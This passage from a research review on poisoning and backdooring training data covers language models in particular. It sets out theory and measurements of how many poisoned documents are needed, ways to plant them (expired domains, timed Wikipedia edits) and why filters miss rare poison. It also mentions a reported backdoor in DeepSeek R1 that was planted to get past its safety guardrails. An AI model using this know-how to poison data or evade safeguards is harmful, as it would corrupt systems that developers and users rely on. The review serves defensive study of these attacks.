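The paper proves the conjecture for several simple problems. In one, the K possible inputs have unrelated labels, so a learner can only memorise them. It needs on the order of K clean examples to have a good chance of seeing the one it is tested on, and an attacker who changes about 1/K of the training set can defeat any defence. In another, inputs fall into K obvious groups and the learner only has to find out which label goes with which group. The paper also proves the conjecture for classes shaped like round Gaussian clouds.

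A more general argument concerns a learner that must tell two distributions apart. Let δ be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. After d examples, the learner's chance of answering "the first one" can differ between the two distributions by at most d × δ, so telling them apart reliably takes at least on the order of 1/δ examples. An attacker can make a training set of n examples from one distribution indistinguishable from a set drawn from the other by changing δ × n examples on average. If δ is 1%, the learner needs at least 50 clean examples for its chance of giving that answer to differ by one half, and the attacker changes about 500 examples on average in a set of 50,000.

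If the conjecture holds, majority voting over subsets is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and the way to improve it is to find learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by training the individual models with better data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training images. This doubled the number of poisoned images they could guarantee against on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a collection of traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

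The conjecture concerns the best possible defence, and ordinary training falls far short of that. In Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5 grid, the tolerable number of poisoned examples under the conjecture would have grown a hundredfold from the smallest training set to the largest, but the number that actually installed the backdoor barely changed. Earlier theoretical work by Gao and co-authors, which Wang and colleagues discuss, concluded that poisoning is defendable whenever the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the training set. A fixed count of 250 documents meets that condition as the corpus grows. The near-constant count is therefore probably a result of training one model on all the data, because the clean data holds enough information to resist the attack but a single model does not use it that way. Applying the theory here is a loose inference, because the conjecture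 and Gao's result are both about classification, not language models that write text.

Wang and colleagues also mention a result that falls between a fixed count and a fixed rate. If an attack would sometimes succeed without poisoning, replacing roughly √n of the n training examples is provably enough to make it succeed. This is square-root growth, or α = 0.5. The requirement that the attack sometimes succeeds without poisoning is a poor fit for a chatbot that never produces gibberish unprompted.

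### Trigger strength and the poison rate

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) exactly solve a very small model of how a single network learns a trigger, which none of the results above describes. They propose it as an explanation for the near-constant count of poisoned samples.

The inputs form two Gaussian clouds, one per class, with their centres on opposite sides of the origin. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, moves each point a distance s in a fixed direction and gives it the other class's label. The direction is the trigger and s is its strength. The classes are the same size, so the poison rate for the whole training set is π/2.

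The classifier computes a score from the input x:

score = w·x + (b/2)(u·x)² + c.

The sign of the score determines the class. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second is a detector that measures how far x extends in the direction u and squares the result. Training sets w, b and c to minimise the average squared error over the poisoned mixture.

Without feature learning, the detector is switched off (b = 0), as in a network whose internal representations stay frozen during training. The poisoned points tilt w along the trigger direction by an amount proportional to π × s. A triggered test input also sits a distance s along that direction, so its score moves by the tilt times s, or π × s². Keeping the attack success rate fixed means keeping π × s² fixed, which gives

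s ∝ π^(−1/2).

With feature learning, u points along the trigger (after an adjustment for how much the clean data varies in each direction). A clean training set gives b = 0, so it is the poison that turns the detector on, and b grows as π × s². The triggered input's squared distance adds another factor of s², so its score moves by π × s⁴, and

s ∝ π^(−1/4).

Poisoning a hundredth as large a share then takes a trigger 3.2 times stronger, compared with 10 times without feature learning.

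The full formulas make it possible to put numbers on this. Let S be the distance from each cloud's centre to the clean decision boundary, and measure both S and s in standard deviations of the clean data. In the limit of rare poison and strong triggers, the attack success rate is

Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) × E/(E + 2)) with E = π × s² without feature learning, and

Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) × E/(E + 4)) with E = π × s⁴ with it.

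Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. We solve for s with a target success rate of 90% and S = 1.5, which gives a clean accuracy of 93%, and get the following strengths.

| Share of the class poisoned | Strength without feature learning | Strength with feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |
| 0.0001% | 2,507 | 59.5 |

Feature learning lets an attacker reach a given success rate with less poison, but it does not raise the highest rate the attacker can reach, which is about 98.5% for both columns. In both cases the poison's effect on clean accuracy is proportional to π², so it is barely noticeable when π is small.

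Fixing u in the ideal direction is a simplification. When Seddik and Seddik trained u along with everything else, on data with 10% of one class poisoned, its alignment with the trigger was between 64% and 95% of the maximum. When poison is rare, the quartic law applies even with partial alignment, as long as the alignment exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of the maximum. This threshold is 32% when π is 1% and about 3% when π is 0.0001%.

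They checked the two exponents on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training points and π from 1% to 36%. The fitted slopes were close to −1/4 and −1/2. For the image datasets, they drew the training points from Gaussian distributions with the same means and covariances as the images, which is a weaker test than using the images themselves. They also found that an actual neural network needed a weaker trigger when its features could change during training, which supports the general direction of the result.

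### Does this explain the near-constant count?

The model contains π but not the training set size n, because it describes a classifier trained on the distribution itself, as if on unlimited data. For a trigger of fixed strength, the formula gives a fixed share of one class that the attacker must poison, in line with the rate hypothesis. At s = 6 that share is about 0.97%, which is about 49 examples in a balanced set of 10,000 and 4,850 in a balanced set of a million.

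Seddik and Seddik describe the finding of Souly and colleagues as a falling poisoned fraction that requires nothing extra from the attacker. But under their own law, the attacker needs a stronger trigger. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the data grows 20-fold, the poisoned fraction π falls 20-fold and the trigger has to become 20^(1/4), or about 2.1, times stronger (about 4.5 times without feature learning). If the data grows 100-fold, the trigger has to become 3.2 times stronger. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every corpus size, and their fine-tuning grids, which also kept the model fixed, are the clearest counterexample to this prediction.

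Perhaps a larger model represents the same trigger more distinctly, so that the trigger's effective strength grows with the model. That strength would have to grow by a factor of about 2.2 between 12 billion and 260 billion tokens, which is conceivable. Nobody has measured this growth, though, and it could not explain the grids, where the model did not change. A theory of the count would need to cover training on a finite number of examples, which Seddik and Seddik leave to future work. They do show that a low poison rate weakens the attack much less in a network that learns features than a linear analysis would predict.

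Theory for linear models agrees with their exponent for the case without feature learning. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, let the attacker use one trigger strength in the training data and another at test time, since a sticker on a real stop sign can only be so big. For a classifier trained with squared error, the weight it places on the trigger direction follows

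weight ≈ A × s / (B + C × s²),

where s is the training strength. Both A and C shrink in proportion to the poison rate r when r is small, while B does not. The weight rises with s, peaks at s = √(B/C) and then declines, because a poisoned example with a very strong trigger is so easy to classify that it needs hardly any weight. The best training strength therefore grows as r^(−1/2). The height of the peak, A/(2√(BC)), shrinks as r^(1/2). At a hundredth of the poison rate, the attacker's best training trigger is ten times stronger, and the model ends up with a tenth of the weight on it, so the trigger at test time would have to be about ten times stronger too. If the attacker has a fixed number of examples, r falls as the training set grows, so this model does not produce a constant count either.

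Flynn and colleagues also worked out that a trigger is most effective along the direction in which the clean data varies least, because the classifier has little there to resist the trigger's effect. They confirmed this with a standard image network, ResNet-18, on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned. Seddik and Seddik's equations agree, since the trigger strength they require is inversely proportional to a quantity T that is largest where the clean data varies least. Their text says the opposite, that a trigger can be weaker along a direction in which the data varies a lot, but this appears to be a slip in wording.

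### Damage to clean performance

Halder and colleagues analyse general damage instead of backdoors. They pretrained language models at different poison rates r and found that the increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly proportional to r^a, with an exponent a that was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. They show that this is surprising because, if the loss changes smoothly with r near its optimum, the parameters move by an amount proportional to r and the damage is generally proportional to r².

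To get other exponents, they built a regression model with P parameters and D training examples. Each clean example carries information about one randomly chosen parameter. The sizes of the examples have a heavy tail. The chance that a size exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme examples. Poisoned examples also concern random parameters, but their labels are wrong. The training procedure clips large values at a level τ. Raising τ preserves more of the rare, informative clean examples but lets each poisoned one do more harm, and the best τ balances the two. The remaining damage depends on how P and D compare.

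| Regime | Damage before choosing τ | Damage at the best τ | Exponent at q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and data grow together | K × τ^(−q) + C × r × τ² | r^(q/(q+2)) | 0.5 |
| Far more data than parameters | (A × τ^(−(q−1)) + B × r × τ)², up to a constant | r^(2−2/q) | 1 |

When parameters and data grow together, each parameter gets only a handful of clean examples. Most parameters get no poisoned examples, but those that do have too little clean data to outweigh them. With ample data, every parameter gets many clean and poisoned examples, and the clean ones dilute the poison. Simulations matched both exponents.

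In both regimes, the formula for damage contains only the poison rate r, so an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data to keep that damage constant. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the data grows 20-fold, the damage at q = 2 falls to about 22% of its former level when the parameters grow too, and to 5% when data is ample.

They also hypothesize that the result extends to language-model training. Stopping after a finite time T leaves some directions in the model's parameters barely learned, which works like clipping at τ = T. For models whose training and evaluation data differ noticeably, which in their experiments were the smaller ones, the damage is proportional to r × T^γ early on and to r² × T^(2γ) later, where γ describes how quickly the influence of the poison builds up. Where the two cross, the damage no longer depends on r, so the exponent is 0. This does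 not imply a constant count, because the crossover time grows as r^(−1/γ), so a lower rate does the same damage only if training lasts much longer. If training time is proportional to corpus size, as in a single pass, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given amount of damage grows as n^(1−γ). That number would be constant only if γ were 1, which they do not claim.

The same model suggests that an attacker who could aim every poisoned example at one parameter would need the same small number of them at any scale, provided parameters and data grow together, as in Chinchilla-optimal training. That parameter would always receive the same few clean examples. Halder and colleagues do not pursue this case. If the data grew while the model stayed the same size, the parameter would receive more clean examples and the attacker would need more poisoned ones. The fine-tuning grids did not show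 that increase, which makes sense if the extra clean examples did not affect what the backdoor relied on.

### Clean data that never mentions the trigger

The usual informal explanation for the near-constant count is that clean data almost never contains the trigger. Adding more clean data therefore gives the model almost no evidence about how to respond to the trigger, so it does little to counter the backdoor.

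A toy calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the log-odds that a model shows the attacker's behaviour are a + b × t, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. If the model gives the behaviour probability p on a training example, one step of gradient descent changes b by

learning rate × t × (1 − p) for a poisoned example.

Clean examples have t = 0, so they do not change b. If triggered inputs start with a 1.8% chance of the behaviour (log-odds of −4), only b changes, and the learning rate is 0.1, then the chance reaches 80% after a little over 90 poisoned examples, whether they are mixed with a thousand clean examples or a billion.

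Clean data could still matter by making the behaviour less likely to begin with. If a hundredfold increase in clean data cut the starting chance a hundredfold, to 0.018%, the attacker would need about 140 poisoned examples, 1.5 times as many as before. The increase is small because the number needed depends on the logarithm of the starting odds, and it would be hard to detect in the experiments so far.

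The calculation also helps to explain why the exact theories give a rate. Seddik and Seddik, and Flynn and colleagues, study the classifier that minimises the average loss, where the influence of the poison is weighted by its share of the data. A single pass of gradient descent instead adds up the updates from individual examples, so the poison's effect depends on the number of poisoned examples. The share matters again if b shrinks towards zero between poisoned examples, as it does under weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If weight decay removed 0.001% of b at every step, the backdoor would lose 1% of its strength over a gap of 1,000 steps between poisoned examples and 63% over a gap of 100,000 steps. The number of poisoned examples needed, which looks constant in today's experiments, could therefore start to rise in much longer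 training runs.

Unlike the toy model, real networks share parameters between triggered and ordinary inputs. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama on 100,000 clean instructions after the poison, the backdoor nearly disappeared, although presumably none of the instructions contained the trigger. In the toy model, b would not have changed. The absence of the trigger can explain why clean data opposes a backdoor weakly, but not why it sometimes removes one. The toy model also implies that halving the learning rate doubles the number of poisoned examples needed, but GPT-3.5 needed only about 1.4 times as many.

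The argument does fit the exact theories if trigger strength is measured relative to the clean data. In Seddik and Seddik's formula, a trigger's strength is the number of standard deviations it lies from ordinary inputs, so a given trigger is stronger when the clean data varies less in its direction. For a string of characters that ordinary text never contains, that variation is close to zero, and even a very low poison rate is enough. The limit is then the number of examples a network needs to learn the association at all, which their model leaves out, rather than the rate.

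These considerations suggest a rough formula for the number of poisoned examples needed:

N* ≈ k + f × n.

Here k is the fixed number needed to learn the behaviour, and f is the share of clean examples that show the model doing something else in the same situation. The count is constant if f is zero, but the attacker needs a constant rate if f × n is much larger than k, as in the malicious-noise argument, where the attacker had to match the clean examples in the disputed group. Nobody has tested the formula directly, but it predicts when the count should stop being nearly constant.

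### False beliefs

A fixed number of poisoned samples should stop being enough as the corpus grows if clean data contradicts the attacker. For example, Zhang and colleagues used a false claim about the sizes of Texas and California. Plenty of ordinary web pages give the correct answer. An attacker promoting the false claim has to compete with those pages, and a larger corpus contains more of them.

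The memorisation problem of Wang and colleagues is a simple version of this. If a corpus has 100 million statements spread evenly over a million unrelated facts, each fact appears about 100 times. Changing what a learner learns about one fact then takes on the order of 100 altered statements, and no defence can raise that number by much. In a corpus of 10 billion statements, each fact appears about 10,000 times and the attacker needs on the order of 10,000 altered statements. The number of poisoned statements needed grows in proportion to the corpus, which is the rate hypothesis.

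The relevant rate is the poisoned share of the text about the fact, not of the whole corpus. A thousand planted documents are 0.0004% of a corpus of 260 million, but if only 5,000 clean documents discuss the subject, they are a sixth of the documents about it. An obscure subject, such as a small company or a minor official, may appear in only a few clean documents, in which case the attacker again needs a nearly fixed number of planted ones. That could change if a larger corpus included more pages on the subject.

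The experiments are compatible with this account but do not establish it. The planted comments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* had a gradual effect, as one would expect if the poison were competing with clean text. However, neither those results nor Zhang and colleagues' results on beliefs compare the same number of planted documents in corpora of different sizes. The strongest indirect evidence is that a few examples contradicting the German backdoor sharply weakened it in GPT-3.5, although those examples came after the poison, not alongside it.

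The same reasoning applies to triggers that occur naturally. Clean data contains almost no examples that counteract a rare trigger such as `<SUDO>`. It probably contains some that counteract Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger, because ordinary code and documentation include paths with the word "anthropic" followed by harmless commands. If one clean document in a million showed such a path, a corpus of 260 million documents would contain 260 of them, and a corpus of 10 billion would contain 10,000. Whether the number of poisoned documents needed would rise in proportion is untested.

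## What an attacker can place in web-scale training data

Whether 250 documents or 0.1% of a corpus is a large budget depends on how much an attacker can get into the data. Most poisoning research assumes some access. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tried to measure that access in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They found two weaknesses in how developers collect web data and estimated how much data an attacker could poison through each, without poisoning anything that other people would use.

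### Buying expired domains

Publishers of large image collections often release a list of links and captions instead of the images, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Users download the images from the original websites, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can choose which images its links return. The captions are fixed in the list, so the attacker controls only the images.

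Carlini and colleagues checked which domains had lapsed and were for sale, and estimated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of every collection they studied for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, a list of 408 million captioned images, that is about 41,000 images, at roughly 15 cents per hundred. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought in eight of the collections. The shares are lower bounds, and the last column multiplies each share by the size of its collection.

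| Collection | Released | Images | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 0.32% | about 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 0.61% | about 610 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 0.17% | about 4,400 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 0.12% | about 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.05% | about 204,000 |
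| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 0.10% | about 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | about 230,000 |

Large collections look safer than small ones by the share of images an attacker can buy, but far more exposed by the number, since the same money buys a thousand times as many images in LAION-2B-en as in PubFig. The share is lower in the large collections partly because they are newer, and fewer of their domains have lapsed.

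An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the images. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains per collection, returned an error to every request and logged who made it. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also tested whether controlling so little of a dataset is enough, by training a model on their own copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 images replaced, or 0.00025% of the total. An attack meant to make the model misclassify one chosen picture worked 60% of the time. A similar attack, meant to get a chosen picture flagged as indecent, worked more than 90% of the time. Neither attack uses a trigger, so they are only indirect evidence about backdoors. At the average price, 1,000 images should cost a couple of dollars, but these attacks needed images with existing captions that suited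 the attacker, and the team budgeted $1,000 for them.

The prices are from 2022 and 2023. Six of the collections now come with cryptographic hashes of the original images, which let a downloader reject any image that has changed. Most open language-model corpora contain the text itself, so they can't be poisoned this way after release. An attacker has to change the pages before the developer collects them.

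### Timing edits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia twice a month, and developers train on those because it does not allow crawlers to scrape the live site. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but if a malicious edit is live when the snapshot process reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot permanently. The process takes articles in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. In 18 months of edit history, about 32% of reversions took more than an hour.

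"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that at least 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would end up in a snapshot if the attacker timed them well. The paper describes this as the ability to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, but adds that limits on editing speed and bans on abusive accounts would probably keep a real attacker well below that. It found that 22 of the 35 other languages it examined were easier to poison than English.

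*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) lists 6.2 million documents from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks in its three-trillion-token corpus, so 6.5% is about 400,000 documents. Since a snapshot takes nearly a day, an attacker would have to make almost five edits a second that survive, and many more that don't.

Later papers quote this result as a share of the whole Dolma corpus, and their figure is probably wrong. Souly and colleagues say an attacker could poison about 0.27% of Dolma through Wikipedia. That number comes from Zhang and colleagues, who multiplied 6.5% by 4.3%, which they give as Wikipedia's share of the data. But Soldaini and colleagues report 4.3 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks out of 3,059 billion, or 0.14%, so someone seems to have read billions of tokens as a percentage. Poisoning 0.27% of Dolma would take about 8.3 billion tokens, nearly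 twice as much text as Dolma takes from Wikipedia and Wikibooks together.

The corrected share is about 0.009%, or 280 million tokens. (This assumes that the poisoned articles are of average length. Both papers also write of 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, although the original estimate was for documents.)

If success depends on the poison rate, the correction matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues used the 0.27% figure to argue that their main budget of 0.1% was practical, but the corrected figure is only about an eleventh of that budget. It is still above the 0.001% at which their gibberish attack worked, and they note that developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training, which would raise it. If success depends on the number of poisoned documents, the correction makes no practical difference, because the 280 million tokens equal about 166,000 documents of 1,680 tokens, the average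 length in the gibberish experiment where 250 documents were enough.

### Looking for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues also searched for signs that someone had already used expired domains for poisoning. In CC-3M they found one domain that had changed hands and now served different images, but it belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than 175 million images had changed since the release. They checked a few thousand of the domains involved, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious. A thousand poisoned images would be easy to miss among so many harmless changes.

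In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator reportedly backdoored DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories that it was trained on, so that users could get past its safety guardrails. The case would be more informative with a count of the planted files and a test with web search turned off, since a chatbot that can search may have read the text while answering.

Companies have a motive to poison training data. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 60 days designed to make AI assistants remember to recommend a product. These prompts target an assistant's memory, not its training data, so they are not data poisoning in the sense used here.

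### A corpus of 15 trillion tokens

No published poisoning experiment has used a corpus anywhere near the size that the largest models call for. Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate that a 500-billion-parameter model should train on 11 trillion tokens, and Soldaini and colleagues mention an open web corpus of 30 trillion. For a hypothetical corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the budgets in the literature come to very different amounts of text:

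| Budget | Tokens | Documents of 1,680 tokens | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Zhang and colleagues' main runs) | 15 billion | about 8.9 million | 0.1% |
| 0.001% (their lowest clearly effective rate) | 150 million | about 89,000 | 0.001% |
| 250 documents (Souly and colleagues) | 420,000 | 250 | about 0.000003% |

All of Dolma's text from Wikipedia and Wikibooks would be only 0.03% of this corpus. An attacker who needs to poison 0.1% of the corpus could not do so even by rewriting every article, while one who needs 250 documents would have to rewrite only a tiny fraction of the articles.

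The last row extrapolates to a corpus 58 times larger than the largest one in the 72-model experiment. The attacker would need about 840 documents if the required number grew at the fastest rate that experiment's main runs allow (an exponent of 0.3), and about 14,400 if it grew in proportion to the corpus. Even the higher figure is far below 8.9 million, because the 0.1% budget was an experimental setting, not a measured minimum.

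### From published pages to training documents

Those are documents that reach the training set, and an attacker has to publish more than that. Let p be the inclusion probability, the chance that a published page survives crawling, filtering and the removal of duplicates. The attacker then needs to publish about

N* / p pages.

If one page in ten survives, an attacker needs, on average, 2,500 pages to place 250 documents in the corpus and about 89 million to make up 0.1% of its 15 trillion tokens. The number of surviving pages varies randomly, so 2,500 pages give the attacker only about an even chance of placing 250 or more. About 2,750 pages would raise the chance to 95%.

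That calculation assumes that each page survives independently, which is unlikely for pages that resemble each other or share a website. A filter that catches one of them may catch them all. In the extreme case, p = 0.1 means a 10% chance that every page gets in and a 90% chance that none do, and publishing more of the same pages doesn't help.

The only direct measurement of p here is for Wikipedia, where a well-timed edit had a 6.5% chance of ending up in the snapshot. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to place 250 poisoned articles in one snapshot.

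The construction of Dolma gives some idea of how much ordinary web text reaches a training set. Soldaini and colleagues cut about 200 terabytes of raw text to 11, or roughly 6%. An attacker's page would probably have better odds, because much of what they removed was text an attacker would have little reason to publish. They removed 61.7% of the web data by size because it was not in English, and the next step removed about 70% of the remaining paragraphs, mostly repeated headers and menus. However, Dolma used only 25 of the 97 available snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so a page that was online only briefly could miss all of them.

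The chance of inclusion also depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn. Zhang and colleagues expect most filters to miss poison written in plain English, such as their product comparisons, but think perplexity-based filters might catch gibberish. The figure of 250 comes from gibberish documents, so the best-measured attack may also be one of the easiest to filter out.

### Does a larger corpus make the attack easier?

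Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning gets easier with scale because a larger corpus gives an attacker more places to plant the same small number of documents. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) repeat the argument more cautiously in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, writing that attacks "might become easier". Their experiment put 100 mislabelled security alerts into a set of 1,100 and fine-tuned two small models on it, so it provides no evidence about scale.

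The 72-model experiment supports half of this argument, the flat count, but nobody in these studies measured how the number of places grows. It probably depends on where the extra data comes from. Suppose the web has W pages worth collecting and a corpus uses n of them, chosen at random. A planted page gets in with probability n/W, so the attacker has to publish

250 × W / n pages.

A developer who goes from using a tenth of the web to using four tenths cuts the number of pages an attacker must plant from 2,500 to 625. The argument therefore holds while a corpus is growing to cover more of the web. Once a developer collects nearly everything, p stops rising. Further growth must then come from sources such as licensed books, text written by other models or repeated passes over the same pages, which give an outsider few new places to plant anything. Stricter filtering would also lower p.

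The same growth would help an attacker who needs a fixed rate r. The number of poisoned documents needed rises in proportion to n, but so does the chance that each page is included, so the attacker has to publish r × W pages at any corpus size. That is a large number, but on this simple model the rate hypothesis does not make large models safer against someone who can publish pages anywhere on the web. It would make them safer if the attacker's pages were always going to be included, because a larger corpus would then only dilute them.

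Anthropic replies that the main obstacle was always access rather than the count, since an attacker with one guaranteed page could make it longer. This argument is convincing for small budgets. At Dolma's average of about 3.8 bytes per token, 420,000 tokens would fill a page of around 1.6 megabytes, but 0.1% of the 15-trillion-token corpus would fill one of about 56 gigabytes, which no crawler would plausibly collect whole. Access is therefore the main obstacle only if an attack needs few poisoned samples, and the rate and count hypotheses disagree about whether it does.

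The measurements by Carlini and colleagues fit this reading. Each weakness they found would have let an attacker control tens or hundreds of thousands of items, at least in theory. That is enough to supply 250 or 2,500 poisoned samples, but not nine million.

### Pages, tokens or training steps

The enlarged page also makes it unclear which unit to use for the attacker's budget. It counts as one page, which is the unit an attacker gains access to, but it contains as many tokens as 250 separate documents. The two attacks may also differ when measured in updates, which are what a model learns from.

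Training programs usually cut long documents into sequences. At 4,096 tokens per sequence, a page of 420,000 tokens becomes about 103 sequences. If the program shuffles sequences across the whole corpus, the page affects up to 103 updates. If it keeps them together, all 103 could fall into one batch of 192 sequences, the size Hu and colleagues used, and affect only one update. The 250 scattered documents would almost certainly affect 250 separate updates, because a corpus of 15 trillion tokens fills about 19 million batches of that size.

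If Souly and colleagues are right that the number of successive poisoned updates matters, the longer page is a weaker attack than the same text spread over many pages. How much weaker depends on how the developer shuffles the data, which an outsider does not control. None of the pretraining experiments tried a single enlarged page, so Anthropic's example is plausible but untested.

Counting pages ignores their length. Dolma's documents average about 700 tokens, less than half the length of the poisoned ones in the gibberish study. A budget of 250 pages taken from that study is therefore based on longer than average pages, and an attacker who can only post short comments would probably need more than 250.

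### How officials and the press describe the threat

Official descriptions of poisoning first used a rate. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the attack classification of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST approved it in March 2025, seven months before Souly and colleagues reported the near-constant count. In a talk on the subject, lead author Vassilev said that poisoning "only ~0.001% of data" can induce failures, and called large-scale poisoning feasible. The figure was meant as a warning, but a developer who treats it as a minimum could find it reassuring. On the 15-trillion-token corpus, it comes to 89,000 documents, more than 350 times the count Souly and colleagues reported.

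By 2026, official assessments were also citing the figure of 250 documents. The count is easier to picture than a tiny percentage and summarizes the evidence so far better, but people are more likely to repeat it without the conditions attached to it.

The conditions are in Anthropic's announcement, which says the number is near-constant "regardless of model and training data size" but limits this, in the same sentence, to its own set-up with simple, low-stakes backdoors. News reports kept different amounts of this:

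- The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* opens with "regardless of model size" and then gives the 13-billion-parameter ceiling, the harmless behaviour and the problem of access further down.
- ITPro reported that it takes "no more than 250 tampered documents" to open a backdoor in a large language model, without the sizes tested or the gibberish. A number that was enough in one set-up has become an upper limit for all of them. Some other backdoors have needed several times as many.
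- heise's *Data Poison in LLMs* applied the result to "Pravda", a Russian network that aims to get propaganda into training data, and concluded that such campaigns would be more threatening than people had thought.

Applying Souly and colleagues' results to propaganda requires the most extrapolation, because they tested nothing like it, and propaganda has to compete with clean text on the same subjects.

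"Any size" should therefore be read as "any of the four sizes tested, up to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens". The evidence is good within that range. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a few hundred documents is a reasonable guess at how many an attacker needs to plant a simple backdoor, and a developer would be unwise to rely on clean data to dilute them. The guess is much weaker for changing how a finished chatbot behaves, since later training often weakens or removes a backdoor.

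Sources also disagree about who benefits from a low count. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes adding a few hundred documents as easy and defending against them as far more work. Anthropic thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the developer inspects the data and the trained model.

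## Testing defences and writing a complete budget statement

Poison is harder to find when it is rare, but most defences are tested on heavily poisoned data. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023) compares detectors on CIFAR-10 at poison rates from 1% to 10%, or 500 to 5,000 images. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests rates from 1% to 50% and calls 1% "extremely low". The 250 documents that backdoored the 13-billion-parameter model made up 0.00016% of its tokens, a rate about 6,000 times lower than 1%.

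### Finding 250 documents among 260 million

That model's corpus would hold about 260 million documents if clean ones average 1,000 tokens. A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents it removes, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean documents it removes. The table shows how a hypothetical filter with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate performs as the poison gets rarer.

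| Poisoned documents | Share of corpus | Poisoned documents removed | Clean documents removed | Poisoned share of what the filter removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 million | 10% | 20.8 million | 234,000 | 99% |
| 2.6 million | 1% | 2.08 million | about 257,000 | 89% |
| 260,000 | 0.1% | 208,000 | about 260,000 | 44% |
| 250 | 0.0001% | 200 | 260,000 | 0.08% |

The filter is equally good in every row. In the last row, a developer would have to search 260,200 documents to find the 200 the attacker planted. At a minute each, that would take more than 4,300 hours.

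Deleting everything the filter flags would remove only 0.1% of the corpus, which a developer would hardly notice. False positives are therefore a minor problem when cleaning the data, though a serious one for an investigation. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) discarded up to a fifth of CIFAR-10 in some tests and still trained classifiers with over 91% accuracy, compared with about 94% without filtering.

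For cleaning, recall matters more, and the recall a developer needs depends on how much the attacker planted. If an attack needs 250 documents and the attacker has placed 1,000, the filter must remove more than 75% of them. In general, it must remove more than

1 − (documents needed / documents placed).

The gibberish attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250, so a cautious developer with 1,000 in the corpus would aim to remove at least 90%, leaving no more than 100. If the attack instead needed 0.1% of the corpus, and 1,000 documents were less than that, they would be harmless without any filter.

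A filter lowers the probability that each poisoned sample is included in the training data, so an attacker facing a filter with 80% recall needs to submit about five times as many. Deleting a random 10% of the data, which *Phantom Transfer* (2026) uses as a control when testing defences, raises the number needed from 250 to only about 280.

A filter with high recall can still leave enough poisoned examples for an attack to succeed. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for training data made of images paired with text. Against one attack, the filter removed 91% of the poisoned examples, but the model trained on the remaining data had an attack score of 94.0%, compared with 93.1% without the filter. In a separate check, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time when Li, Xiao and colleagues deleted only the poisoned examples that the filter had caught, and 1.6% of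 the time when they deleted all of the poisoned examples. A defence paper should therefore report the percentage of poisoned examples removed, how many remain, and whether those are enough for the attack to succeed.

### Defences that take the budget as an input

Some filters need to be told how much poison to expect. The best-known is Spectral Signatures, which Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, tested on CIFAR-10. It works in several steps:

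1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, collect the network's internal representations of the images and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which these representations vary most, and score each image by how far it lies along that direction.
4. Delete the images with the highest scores in every class, one and a half times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned images.
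5. Train a new network on the rest.

Tran and colleagues' smallest attack used 250 poisoned images, which is 5% of a class and 0.5% of the dataset. If the defender correctly guesses the number of poisoned images, the defence deletes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, to remove those 250.

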